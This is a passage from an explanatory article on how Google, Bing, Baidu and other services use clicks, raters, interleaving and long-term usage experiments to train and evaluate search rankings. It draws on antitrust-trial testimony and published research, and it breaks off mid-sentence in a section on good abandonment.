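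Google trained RankEmbed on a sample of searches from a single month. It is very fast and works well for common queries but can do badly on rare ones. A later version is partly named after BERT, a language model that Google added to improve how the system handles the meanings of words.

RankBrain needed more data, and at first it used the same 13 months' worth as Navboost. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google could not train it on ratings alone. Google also has to retrain it regularly so that it reflects recent events.

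A staff newsletter about a third model, DeepRank, suggests what each kind of data is good for. According to the newsletter, DeepRank seemed able to learn the common sense and understanding of language that raters use to estimate relevance, but it did not have nearly enough capacity to learn all the world knowledge it would need to "completely encode user preferences". Nayak said that this reflected the cost of training the model, not a permanent limit on such models, and pointed out that chatbots now learn a great deal about the world from web pages.

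Fine-tuning on ratings is a version of Lehman's third step, because the ratings correct what the model has learned from clicks. It is also limited by the shortage of ratings, which are enough to make broad corrections, such as ranking a certain kind of page lower, but not to correct millions of individual associations. Where raters have scored nothing similar, the model's ranking will presumably still reflect what users clicked.

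### What Google has said about clicks

For years, Google avoided telling the public that it used clicks to rank pages. Lehman testified that the company had acknowledged using clicks to evaluate its search systems but tried not to confirm that it used them in ranking. He said Google did not flatly deny the practice, but emphasized how difficult it was to rank pages with clicks.

He said the reason for the secrecy was that more people would generate fake clicks if Google confirmed that clicks affected ranking. But he also said that pretty much everybody already knew and that Google was already under attack, which was why some employees questioned the secrecy. The public position was also misleading because it acknowledged the use of clicks in evaluation, where Google gives more weight to raters, but obscured their use in ranking, where Lehman's 2020 presentation called learning from logs "the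 main mechanism".

Nayak said in 2025 that Google avoids simply "predicting clicks". This is compatible with *Unified Click Prediction* if the emphasis is on "simply", since Lehman also thought that a search engine that only predicted clicks would be a bad one. But his strategy started with predicting clicks, and Google trained several of its main ranking models on clicks. Nayak's statement describes the limits Google puts on click prediction, but readers could easily take it to mean that Google doesn't predict clicks.

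Google may depend on clicks less than it used to. Lehman testified that an important machine learning system introduced after his 2020 presentation used no user data. He also testified that he had written the presentation partly to cheer up a team stuck at home during the pandemic. Nayak said in his call that Google's models increasingly use less data, such as 90 or 60 days' worth. These statements helped Google, which wanted to show that its advantage did not rest on the scale of its data. But Kim's notes suggest that clicks still matter, since he warned that competitors with access to Google's click data could easily work out how its ranking signals operate. That warning also helped Google, because the court was then considering whether to make it share the data.

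### A test on Baidu's search data

Outsiders can't test Lehman's strategy on Google's data, but Baidu has released data that allows a similar test. It contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, with users' clicks, and about 7,000 queries for which experts graded pages from 0 to 4. Researchers can train a model on the clicks and then check how well its ranking agrees with the experts' grades.

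Baidu's team had tried four methods of correcting clicks for position bias, and overall none did significantly better than a model that ignored the bias. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected errors in that comparison because a random ordering of the pages had outscored every model. They removed placeholder entries that made up more than a fifth of the data, trained new language models from scratch and compared the methods again.

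One of the methods, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to clicks in positions that users look at less often. If users look at the first position 90% of the time and a lower one 40% of the time, a click in the lower position counts 2.25 times as much as one in the first. Another, the two-tower model, learns one number for the position and one for how well the page suits the query, and adds them to predict a click. It then ranks pages using only the second number.

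The table shows the results for three of the language models, which differ only in how they treat position. The error is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what users did. The ranking score adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with less weight on those further down.

| Correction for position bias | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Ranking score from experts' grades (higher is better) |
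|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 7.251 |
| Two-tower model | 0.218 | 7.456 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.222 | 6.296 |

Both corrections improved the prediction of clicks, but inverse propensity scoring made the ranking much worse, with a score below the roughly 6.69 that a random ordering had achieved in a preliminary test. In a larger comparison of smaller models, every correction that the team tested for click prediction improved it, but none consistently improved the ranking more than slightly, as judged by experts.

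BM25, the simplest baseline, ranked pages better than any of the models Hager and colleagues trained on clicks. It is a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query. Google's traditional approach to ranking resembled BM25, according to Nayak's notes. When the researchers gave a model the BM25 score as an input and trained it on clicks, the model learned to disregard some of what made the formula useful to the experts, and it ranked pages worse than BM25 alone.

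Hager and colleagues considered the possibility that users and experts want different things, but they could not rule out other explanations. The models learned from results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, while the experts also graded pages from the top 1,000. A model trained on few irrelevant pages has little chance to learn to recognize them, a problem BM25 does not have. Also, fewer than 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. The researchers could rule out the simple explanation that Baidu's users had no position bias to correct, because several methods of measuring it found a strong one.

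The test also left out much of what Google does. Hager and colleagues used only clicks and positions, although Baidu's data includes how long users stayed on a page, and they did not tune their models on experts' grades. The 2023 WSDM Cup, a competition on the same data, came closer to Google's approach by letting teams train language models on clicks and then use some of the grades. The top teams all combined the language models with traditional measures such as BM25 and tuned the combination on the grades. They reported much better rankings than Baidu's original team, but because they were trying to win, they did not run the comparisons that would show how much of the gain came from clicks. The Baidu result is therefore good evidence against stopping after Lehman's first two steps, but it provides little evidence of how well the third works.

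Later research has examined why ranking models can learn poorly from clicks. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) discusses a finding from earlier studies that two-tower models get worse at ranking as the search engine that collected the clicks gets better. One possible reason is that a good search engine rarely changes the order of its results. If converter A is always first and converter B always second, A's 27 clicks to B's 16 could equally be due to A's better page or its higher position, and collecting more clicks would not show which. Hager and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely for Baidu, because their different estimates of position bias agreed. But the problem would affect any company that improved its ranking with clicks and then tried to learn from clicks on the improved ranking.

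Another approach is to have a large language model grade the pages, which avoids position bias because the model reads every page it grades. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) describes this approach as especially promising for less common queries, where clicks are sparse. It also warns that these grades may not fully replace clicks, which carry information about what users prefer.

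## Interleaving at Yahoo, Bing and Google

The models researchers trained on Baidu's clicks often ranked pages differently from its experts. Clicks have matched judges' assessments much better in the narrower task of choosing between two finished rankings. Search companies do this with interleaving, a live experiment that mixes both rankings into one list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result. The computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed it in 2002.

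### How to mix two rankings

Joachims's original version, balanced interleaving, begins with a coin toss to decide which ranking goes first. The algorithm then alternates between the rankings, adding the next result from each to the mixed list unless it is already there. If the user clicks one result, the ranking that placed it higher wins the search. If the user clicks several, the analyst goes down both rankings until the lowest clicked result appears in either one, and the ranking with more clicked results down to that depth wins.

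This can unfairly favor one ranking. Suppose ranking A lists pages P, Q and R, and ranking B lists Q, R and P. B places both Q and R higher than A does, so B would win two times out of three if a user clicked at random. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes this bias, which arises when two rankings are identical except for a small shift or insertion.

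Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How does clickthrough data reflect retrieval quality?*, introduced an alternative called team-draft interleaving. It combines two rankings into one list in rounds, much as two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking goes first. That ranking contributes its highest result that is not yet in the list, then the other ranking does the same. The user sees the results in the order they were added, without being told which ranking each came from, and a click counts for the ranking that contributed the result.

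For example, suppose A lists P, Q and R, B lists Q, S and P, and the page has room for three results.

| Place on the page | Who picks | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, which wins the first toss | P | A's top result |
| 2 | B, which has the other pick in the round | Q | B's top result |
| 3 | B, which wins the second toss | S | B's highest result not yet on the page |

The user sees P, Q and S, and clicks Q. Both rankings contain Q, but B picked it, so B wins the search by one click to none. If B had won the first toss, Q would have appeared above P, but A would still have picked P and B would still have picked Q. If A had won the second toss, it would have skipped Q, which was already in the list, and added R.

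The analyst adds up the winners over many searches. The usual preference score is

score = (wins for A + ½ × ties) / (wins for A + wins for B + ties) − ½

A score of zero means users have no preference, and a positive score means they prefer A. The single search in the example gives 0/1 − ½, or −0.5, the lowest score possible. If A wins 430 searches, B wins 390 and 180 are ties, the score is 520/1,000 − ½, or 0.02. Leaving ties out, as some analysts do, would raise this score to about 0.024, but it never changes which ranking is ahead.

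### Why one list needs less traffic

Interleaving removes much of the position bias in clicks. Each ranking gets the first pick about half the time, so a habit of clicking the top result helps both rankings equally.

An A/B test, the ordinary live experiment with separate groups of users, also treats positions fairly. But people differ greatly in what they search for and how readily they click, so an A/B test needs enough users for those differences to average out. In an interleaved test, the same person compares both rankings on the same query at the same moment.

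An A/B test can also miss a preference. Suppose two rankings differ only in the order of their top two results, X and Y, and every user looks at both and clicks the one they prefer. Everyone clicks once, so both groups have the same number of clicks per user even if 60% prefer Y. In a mixed list, the ranking with Y on top always supplies Y and the other always supplies X, so the ranking with Y on top wins 60% of searches, for a score of 0.10.

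Greg Linden (2008) reported in *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* that the researchers attributed their success with interleaving mainly to the easier task it gives searchers, which is to express a relative preference. In an A/B test, each group sees only one of the rankings, so experimenters have to infer the preference from how each group behaves.

### Making arXiv's search worse on purpose

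To test a click measure, researchers need pairs of rankings where they already know which one is better. Radlinski and colleagues made such pairs with the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They started with its normal ranking and built two series of worse ones. In the first, they discarded information about the parts of a paper, such as its title and authors, and then also shuffled the top results. In the second, they swapped two, and then four, of the top results with results from further down.

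When separate groups of users saw different rankings, none of eight ordinary measures of their behaviour reliably put the rankings in the right order. The measures included the share of searches without a click, the position of the clicks and the time before the first click. Both balanced and team-draft interleaving consistently identified the better ranking.

The ordinary measures may have failed partly because arXiv has far fewer users than a web search engine, and a larger experiment would have had less noise. But the interleaved tests worked despite modest traffic. A weakness of the study is that the researchers had damaged the rankings heavily, while engineers usually have to choose between two versions that are almost equally good. The researchers also had no judges' grades for arXiv's results, so they could not test whether interleaving would agree with judges on less obvious cases.

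### Five comparisons at Bing

Radlinski and Craswell (2010) addressed both problems in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, using five pairs of rankings from Bing's normal development work. Three pairs came from comparing three major revisions, A, B and C, with one another. The other two involved minor changes, D and E. D changed how Bing handled rare queries, and E slightly adjusted settings that affected many queries.

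Trained judges graded the top ten results from each ranking on a five-point scale for about 12,000 queries. For the interleaved tests, Bing showed team-draft lists to a small share of its users until it had about 220,000 searches with clicks for each pair of rankings. A faulty set-up reduced this to 190,000 for A against C. Each test ran from Tuesday to Friday, so weekends could not distort the comparison.

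The main measure of the judges' opinion was normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for good results near the top. If grades run from 0 to 4, a result with grade *g* at position *j* earns

(2^g − 1) / log(j + 1)

The top grade is therefore worth 15 units before the discount for position, and the next grade is worth 7. The researchers added the credit for the first five results and divided the sum by the highest possible sum for that query.

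In the table, a positive score means that the ranking Bing's developers expected to be better won more searches than the other. A score of 1.4 means that it won 51.4% of the searches that didn't end in a tie. For the last two columns, the researchers ignored clicks on results that both rankings listed in the same order at the top, because the coin toss alone decides which ranking gets credit for them.

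| Pair | Judges' difference in NDCG (points out of 100) | Interleaving score, all searches | Share of searches affected | Interleaving score, affected searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.41 | 1.4 | 40.3% | 3.5 |
| B and C | 0.83 | 1.2 | 36.8% | 3.2 |
| A and B | 0.58 | 0.9 | 38.5% | 2.1 |
| D, rare queries | 0.20 | 0.6 | 7.1% | 6.9 |
| E, settings | 0.01 | −0.4 | 28.6% | −1.1 |

Judges and users agreed on the direction of the first four and put all five in the same order of size. The correlation between NDCG and interleaving was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

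That correlation comes from five points that are not fully independent. The judges' difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two major differences (0.58 + 0.83 = 1.41). The agreement on direction is better evidence than the exact correlation, although it too comes from a few changes at one company.

Radlinski and Craswell also measured how much data each method needs. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and counted how often a sample favoured the same ranking as the full data. Interleaving was consistent only 60% to 80% of the time with 1,000 searches, depending on the pair, and 95% of the time with about 50,000. Judges needed about 5,000 queries to be as reliable on the major changes and more than 10,000 on the minor ones.

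These figures are close to what chance predicts. If each search is a win for one side or the other, the standard error of the score is

1 / (2√n)

where *n* is the number of searches. With 1,000 searches, that is 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than any of the preferences in the table. With 50,000 it falls to 0.22 points, and even the smallest preference, 0.4 points, is nearly two standard errors.

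Judging ten results for each of 5,000 queries takes at least 50,000 ratings, so a rating and a search with a click gave roughly the same amount of information. For a company with users, searches cost much less than ratings. But the company can reuse its ratings, while clicks on a mixed list are mainly useful for comparing the two rankings in that list.

Clicks can also show which result decided a comparison. In the test of A against C, either A or C won in 27 searches for "shaun cassidy ruby and the rockits", a query about an actor and his television series. C had ranked the actor's Wikipedia page higher, and clicks on that page decided 19 of those searches, all in C's favour.

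### Where judges and users disagreed

Pair E is the exception. Users preferred the ranking that Bing's developers had expected to be worse, and with 220,000 searches the preference was nearly four standard errors from zero. The difference in NDCG, based on the judges' ratings, was so small that its direction was still uncertain after 10,000 queries.

Two other measures based on the judges' grades contradicted the clicks more directly, since both favoured the developers' choice. These were precision, which is the share of the top results that are relevant, and mean average precision (MAP), which also rewards a ranking for putting relevant results early. MAP favoured the developers' choice in about 85% of samples of 10,000 queries, but the difference was never statistically significant. In Pair E, therefore, users had a small but clear preference, while judges had almost none.

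Part of the conflict came from how the researchers had used the grades. Precision and MAP treat each page as either relevant or not, and Radlinski and Craswell had counted only the top two grades as relevant. When they included the third grade, both measures behaved more like NDCG. This suggests that the change had mostly moved pages near that borderline, where the result depends more on the analyst's cutoff than on the judges.

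Judges and users also responded to different parts of the page. NDCG changed for 63.5% of queries in pair E, but only 28.6% of searches had a click that could distinguish the rankings. A change in fourth place alters the judges' score even if no user looks that far down. The sample of judged queries was also a few years old, so it differed somewhat from the mix of searches users were making. The researchers did not establish which of these differences caused the disagreement, or report whether Bing launched the change.

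In pair D, the ranking that scored higher depended on the measure, even though every measure used the same judges' grades. On large samples of queries, the old ranking scored higher on precision, while the new one, which users preferred, scored higher on NDCG and MAP. On small samples, the old ranking scored higher on MAP too, because the change slightly hurt many common queries and greatly helped a few rare ones, which a small sample usually missed.

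In *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012) combined data from Bing, arXiv and a second web search engine, Yahoo, and compared interleaving with judges' grades and ordinary click measures. Interleaving also broadly agreed with the judges in this larger collection, so the earlier result is less likely to be peculiar to Bing. The disagreement over pair E remained because the collection included the same Bing data.

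Chapelle and colleagues also showed how to learn better rules for crediting clicks. The earlier Bing study first gave every clicked result equal credit, then tried giving more to results further down the page. With 10,000 searches, this raised the consistency of the outcome from 91.3% to 93.5%, possibly because people often click the first result out of habit, while someone who scrolls to the fifth has probably rejected the four above it.

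### Google's test of a shorter memory

Google ran both a side-by-side test and an interleaved live test before it cut Navboost's data from 18 months to 13 in 2017. The two tests can catch different problems, because raters in a side-by-side test compare whole lists of results, while interleaving records the choices of people who want the answer. Google found no meaningful change in quality and went ahead with the cut.

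Nayak described the live test to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia only to correct a government lawyer, who had suggested that some users saw one version and some the other. Nayak said each user saw a single list with results from both sides. He said Google had "a particular technique to decide which side is better", but did not say which, so it could have been team-draft or something else.

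The two men also disagreed about how much the decision mattered. When the lawyer called it a big decision, Nayak replied, "It was a decision." Playing it down suited Google's defence too. He later said it wasn't so important in the scheme of things, though he agreed he would not have approved the cut without adequate experiments.

The public testimony omits how many searches or side-by-side ratings Google collected, the preference score, its margin of error, and how large a loss the reviewers would have considered meaningful. Without these numbers, readers can't judge whether the tests were large enough for a finding of no loss to be reassuring.

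Rare queries are the main concern, because a rare query may have received its only clicks 15 months ago. Popular queries collect plenty of clicks in 13 months, and a full year also covers seasonal searches. Suppose the cut affected 1% of searches, and 55% of users in those searches preferred the old version. Over all searches, the preference for the old version would be only 0.05 percentage points above an even split, and Google would need about 3.8 million searches for a preference that small to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. If it counted only the affected searches, it would need about 384 of them, which it would find in about 38,000 searches.

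Bing's pair D shows how an overall average can hide a large effect on some searches. The change to rare queries made a difference of 0.6 points over all searches, but 6.9 points in the searches it affected. Google's engineers found no meaningful change from the Navboost cut, which is strong evidence if they analyzed the affected searches separately. If they looked only at the overall average, they could have missed a loss for people with unusual queries.

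### Interleaving in online shops and other services

Online shops have adopted interleaving on a large scale. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, a paper on Amazon's search, reports 75 large interleaved experiments. The paper argues that because the test is so sensitive, a company can rely less on repeated rounds of offline evaluation and test more ideas directly on users.

Another Amazon paper, *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, describes a way to correct the bias in the original method. It reports ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. If interleaving therefore needs one-sixtieth of the traffic, a two-month test could finish in about a day. The results also correlated highly with the corresponding A/B measures, so the company can translate an interleaving score into terms its managers already use.

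This validation differs from the Bing study's. A/B tests also measure what users do, so their agreement with interleaving shows that interleaving measures behaviour efficiently, but not that the behaviour reflects quality as a judge would see it. This distinction is easy to overlook as companies move away from judges. The Airbnb paper calls interleaving a significant development because it marked a shift away from the traditional reliance on human annotators in evaluating web search.

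*Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used team-draft interleaving to compare five systems that suggest related data sets on GESIS Search, a non-commercial service for social scientists. Five systems make ten pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one will seem to have a winner by chance.

The researchers therefore used a stricter standard, the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For each pair, they first calculated how often a result at least that lopsided would occur if users had no preference. The correction requires this probability to be below 0.01 divided by ten for the most lopsided pair, below 0.01 divided by nine for the next, and so on until a pair fails. Suppose the most lopsided result were 550 wins to 450. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 0.2% of the time, which is low enough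 for a single test at the 1% level but above the 0.1% threshold for the first of ten. A commercial search team that tries dozens of versions of one idea also runs enough tests that some may appear to succeed by chance.

### What a mixed list cannot show

The coin toss evens out positions but doesn't correct for the appeal of titles and snippets, so a ranker that favors clickbait can win an interleaved test just as it can win an A/B test. Radlinski and Craswell's scoring counted only which results users clicked, so a page that users left after two seconds earned as much credit as one they read to the end.

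Interleaving also can't evaluate a change to the whole page, such as a slower load time or a different layout, because results from both rankings appear on the same page and share the effect. Maps and images are also difficult to interleave because search engines usually group them in blocks. Picking results one at a time can break up a block and produce a page worse than either original, although researchers have designed versions of interleaving that keep blocks together.

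Mixing two rankings can hide a fault that an engineer needs to find. If all the top results in one ranking make the same point, alternating them with results from the other gives users a more varied page, and they may never notice the repetition. A rater who sees the two original lists side by side probably would. Mixing can also create repetition. At Bing, each ranking avoided near-copies of a page, but the two could return different copies, so the researchers made each ranking skip any result that was very similar to one already picked.

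A search without a click counts for neither ranking, even if the user found the answer on the results page. Because every user in the test sees results from both rankings, an analyst can't tell whether one of them would make people search more or less in the following weeks. To measure that, a company has to show each ranking to a separate group of users.

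## Worse results that produced more searches at Bing, and Google's usage study

Bing once ran such a test by accident, when a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more queries than the control group, and Bing earned over 30% more revenue from each of them. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by the company's own measures.

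Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), who worked at Microsoft, explain the result in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, so the number of queries went up. The ads looked more relevant next to the bad results, so people clicked them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money at first but sends customers to competitors over time.

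### Users, sessions and queries

Bing's share of searches in a month is the number of queries on Bing divided by the number on all search engines. Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's own count into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In the invented example below, worse results immediately raise queries per session, while the other two factors fall more slowly.

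| Invented example | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Bad results, first month | 1,000 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 22,540 |
| Bad results, a year later | 900 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 18,216 |

In the first month, total queries rise by 13% even though people come back slightly less often. A year later, total queries are 9% below where they started.

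An experiment can't measure the first factor, because the company decides how many users go into each group. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will attract more users in the long run. The third factor, queries per session, is ambiguous, since a rise may mean that users are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Bing would ideally try to reduce queries per task, as long as users still finished the task, but it is hard to tell from the logs where one task ends and the next begins.

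That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its main criterion for experiments because satisfied people should come back more often. Bing also considers revenue, which it weighs against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a later book. Bing's blog post *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* gives the example of adding extra links to ads, which raised revenue but worsened the user measures, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing then showed fewer ads per query, and the change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

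### A measure that hardly moves

A practical drawback of sessions per user is that almost nothing Bing does changes it much. Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that the effects of thousands of Bing experiments on this measure were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. If an experiment appeared to raise sessions per user by 2%, he would suspect an error, since that is eight standard deviations from the average.

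Detecting such small effects takes a lot of data, and running the experiment for longer barely helps. The margin of error for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(s / m) / √n

where *m* is the average number of sessions per user, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of users. For most measures, *s*/*m* stays about the same while *n* grows, so the margin shrinks. But as the weeks pass, the gap between frequent and occasional searchers widens faster than the average rises. Kohavi and colleagues found that these two trends nearly cancelled out, and the whole expression changed by less than 10% over 31 days. To get a more precise answer, Bing has to put more users into the experiment each day.

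A longer test is still useful if the effect takes time to appear. It is hard to tell from the bug whether it does, because Kohavi and colleagues don't report how long that experiment ran or what happened to sessions per user.

### An old ranking for a million people

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 with 2.2 million American users. The paper does not name the search engine, but two of its authors worked at Microsoft and its acknowledgments include Bing's relevance team. The experiment deliberately gave about half the users an older ranking system with a simpler machine learning model, which scored about three points lower on NDCG, the measure based on raters' grades.

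For the query "yahoo email", for example, the old system put Yahoo's home page first, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page. Almost every query had at least one difference in the top ten, but many kept the same top three or five, so plenty of users would have noticed little change.

Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day and stayed about 1% above the control group for two weeks. Sessions per user went up for three days, then gradually declined, and the drop took almost two weeks to reach statistical significance.

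Song and colleagues attribute the early rise to the extra effort people made to complete their tasks. That fits the queries per session, which were clearly higher from the start. But the rise in sessions was too small to be significant and may have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues warn that the first few days of an experiment often seem to show a trend, and give an example from a test in which both groups saw the same thing. The later decline is more convincing. Extra days do little to reduce the noise in sessions per user, so the drop probably became significant because it was growing.

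Song and colleagues also measured the query success rate. They counted a query as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds, a form of long click. The success rate fell significantly as soon as the old ranking went live, correctly indicating that the results were worse. The time between queries also fell, because dissatisfied users quickly tried again.

| Measure | First days with the old ranking | After two weeks | Verdict of a two-week test |
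|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per session | Clearly up | Still up | Wrong, if more queries count as success |
| Sessions per user | Slightly up | Down, just significant | Right, but only just |
| Successful queries | Clearly down | Down | Right |

A team that counted total queries would probably have chosen the old, worse ranking after two weeks. Over the whole test, users of the old ranking were active on an average of 4.500 days, about 0.3% fewer than the control group's 4.515. If sessions had fallen by the same proportion while queries per session rose 1%, total queries would still have been about 0.7% higher. The Bing bug would presumably also have passed a two-week test on queries and revenue, unless its large early gains had disappeared by then.

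### What people did after a bad result

The averages include many people who never saw a bad page, so Song and colleagues also looked for people who had. Raters graded the results of both rankings, and the researchers picked out about 450 queries for which the old ranking's top three results were much worse. They then found about 5,000 people in each group who first typed one of these queries at least three weeks into the test. Until then, the two groups had behaved similarly.

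Within a few days of that first bad result, users of the old ranking had about 5% fewer sessions than the control group, and the gap peaked at 20%. But the number of different queries they made rose for six or seven days, as people reworded their searches, then fell below the control group's.

They also changed what they searched for. Before the bad results, about 40% of their queries were navigational, or searches for a particular site such as Facebook. The share began to climb after three days and reached 64% on one day near the end. People seem to have kept using the search engine for easy tasks but stopped trusting it with hard ones, which they may have taken to a competitor.

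This can make click data misleading in the opposite direction. According to Song and colleagues, the share of queries with a click fell in the first week after the bad result but later recovered to about the control group's level, because easy queries nearly always get a click. An analyst who looked only at the later click rate might conclude that the problem had gone away, when users had lowered their expectations.

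These figures come from a small group of users who saw some of the worst results in the test, so a typical ranking change would have a much smaller effect. But they help explain why overall sessions declined slowly. People first saw bad results on different days, so at any moment some were still in the first week afterward, when they search more. A user in a two-week test may therefore have had much less than two weeks of experience with the problem.

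Song and colleagues recommend running such tests for at least two weeks. They also tried to predict the later effects from earlier behaviour. Their model used three weeks of data on frequent users to predict whether a person would have more sessions in the fourth week than in the third, and it was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of past sessions alone was almost useless as a predictor, while clicks and queries without clicks were among the best.

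### Effects that outlast the experiment

Bad results can affect people even after the company has fixed them. In a 47-day Bing experiment, possibly the one already described, Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking both groups after everyone had gone back to the same search engine. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In a separate case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later.

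The same effect can spoil the next test. Bing, Google and Yahoo all sorted users into fixed groups and reused those groups for one experiment after another. If people who have just had bad results become the control group for a new change, the change can look good because that group is still searching less. Kohavi and colleagues recommended reshuffling users before every experiment.

### Google's study of IS and usage

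Google judges most changes by IS, its score from raters, so it needed to know whether a higher score made people search more. Pandu Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that his team had long believed "almost as an article of faith" that improving such scores made search more helpful. To test this, the researchers treated usage as a stand-in for helpfulness, on the theory that people who find a search engine useful will use it more often and for more tasks.

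An internal presentation describes the effect on usage when Google made its results worse by one point of IS. One point is a large change, about twice what Google estimated it would lose by removing Wikipedia. Google redacted the size of the effect, but Nayak called the study remarkable because people responded to changes that almost nobody consciously notices.

Within the range that Google tested, the relationship was roughly a straight line:

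change in usage = b × change in IS

The redacted figure is in effect *b*, the change in usage for each point. The researchers cautioned that the line might not continue outside that range. If Google made search much worse, for example, it might reach a point where far more people left than the line predicts.

The study came up again that afternoon, when a government lawyer showed Nayak a slide with the warning that changes scoring very well on Google's metrics "may not impress users". According to the slide, users may have years of experience with a topic, while raters have only a few minutes to understand it. Nayak accepted that a rise in IS might not please every user, but he told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the growth experiments had shown that people use search more in aggregate when IS improves.

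This is the best evidence so far for Google's decision to trust raters over clicks. Live experiments can make a better ranking look worse, as Nayak said of page quality, but his account suggests that people's use of search eventually matches the raters' judgments. The Bing test also supports this, since people came back more often with the ranking that raters preferred. In both cases the raters' scores matched longer-term measures of behaviour, though they conflicted, or could have conflicted, with some short-term ones. However, the Google study used IS as a whole, so it doesn't show that improving page quality alone has the same benefit.

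Nayak did not say how long the experiments lasted or exactly how Google measured usage. If usage meant the number of searches, and Google's users reacted as Bing's did, a two-week test might have found that lower quality increased usage. Google found the opposite, so it presumably ran the experiments for long enough or counted something closer to tasks than to searches.

### Small effects or big ones?

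The same research later became evidence against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Ryan Moulton, who had worked on Google's ranking as an engineer for over 18 years and had set up the experiments, complained on X in May 2025 that the judge thought the experiments' effects were small when they were big. In the posts, which Search Engine Roundtable collected, he said the court case had turned research meant to improve the product into an argument that Google had no incentive to improve it.

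The size of the effects mattered because a company that can make its product worse without losing customers probably has little competition. Moulton did not publish the redacted figure. Replying to another user, he agreed that the judge seemed to have concluded that "1% is basically zero", but it is unclear from the exchange exactly what the 1% measured.

Suppose, for illustration, that one point of IS is worth 1% of Google's searches. An engineer would see that as an enormous gain from a change that users don't consciously notice, while a judge might conclude that Google could damage its results considerably and keep 99% of its business. Nayak estimated that Google was three or four points ahead of Bing, so on the same assumption Google could fall to Bing's level and lose only 3% or 4% of its searches. But that drop is several times larger than the one in the presentation, and the researchers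 warned that the relationship might not hold for larger drops.

Moulton also argued that the study understated the effects because it compared two very noisy quantities. He was right about the statistics in at least one respect. If analysts estimate the line from many ranking changes, and raters measure each change in IS with some random error, then

estimated b = true b × V / (V + E)

where *V* is the variance of the true changes in IS and *E* is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, the estimate will be half the true value. This would be a serious problem for ordinary launches, which typically move IS by a fraction of a point. It would matter much less in an experiment that deliberately lowered IS by a whole point, because the error would be small in comparison.

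A second reason for an underestimate is that worse results affect the number of searches in two opposite ways. Moulton wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, but the Bing tests suggest they also need more searches for each task. If tasks fall by 3% and searches per task rise by 2%, total searches fall by only 1.1%. Moulton said Google tries to count the extra searches as a negative, though he couldn't share details. He also recommended a paper on measuring these effects and pointed out that short-term and long-term usage can move in opposite directions.

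Moulton had an obvious interest in defending his work and his employer. He said that Google keeps its search engineers so separate from its advertising business that he never learned how the experiments affected revenue. He could therefore say how much people used search, but not whether worse results would have cost Google money. At Bing, the bug had raised revenue while making the results worse.

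Even if the effects were small, that alone would be weak evidence of a monopoly. Bing had a much larger competitor that its users could easily have switched to. Yet when Bing gave about a million users an outdated ranking for 47 days, they were active on only 0.3% fewer days, and Song and colleagues found no sign that more of them had left. People seem to change search engines slowly even when they have a good alternative. An experiment on a small share of users also doesn't measure what might happen if everyone's results got worse, when bad reviews and complaints from friends could persuade more people to leave.

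## Answers that satisfy the user without a click

A company that counts clicks can also undervalue a change that saves users from having to click. If the results page already shows tomorrow's weather, most people read it and leave. Search researchers call this good abandonment. In the logs it looks much like a user giving up, and AI-written answers have made it far more important to tell the two apart.

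### Haahr's two pages

In a 2016 talk at SMX West, a conference for search marketers, Google ranking engineer Paul Haahr described two pages, P1 and P2, that both answer the user's query. P1 gives the answer only on the page itself, while P2's answer also appears in its snippet. The example is recorded in Sugarrae's *A Call for a Search Discussion*, marketing consultant Rae Hoffman's notes on the talk.

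Suppose two rankings put different pages first. With ranking A, the user clicks on the first result and finds the answer. With ranking B, the user reads the answer in the first result's snippet and leaves. In a live experiment, A gets a click and B gets none, so B looks worse, although its users got the answer sooner.

Better click measures don't fix this. The user probably stays on P1 to read it, so A wins on long clicks too. Interleaving also favours A. In the half of searches where A wins the coin toss, P1 is on top and the user clicks it, so A wins. In the other half P2 is on top and nobody clicks, so the search is a tie. A's preference score is

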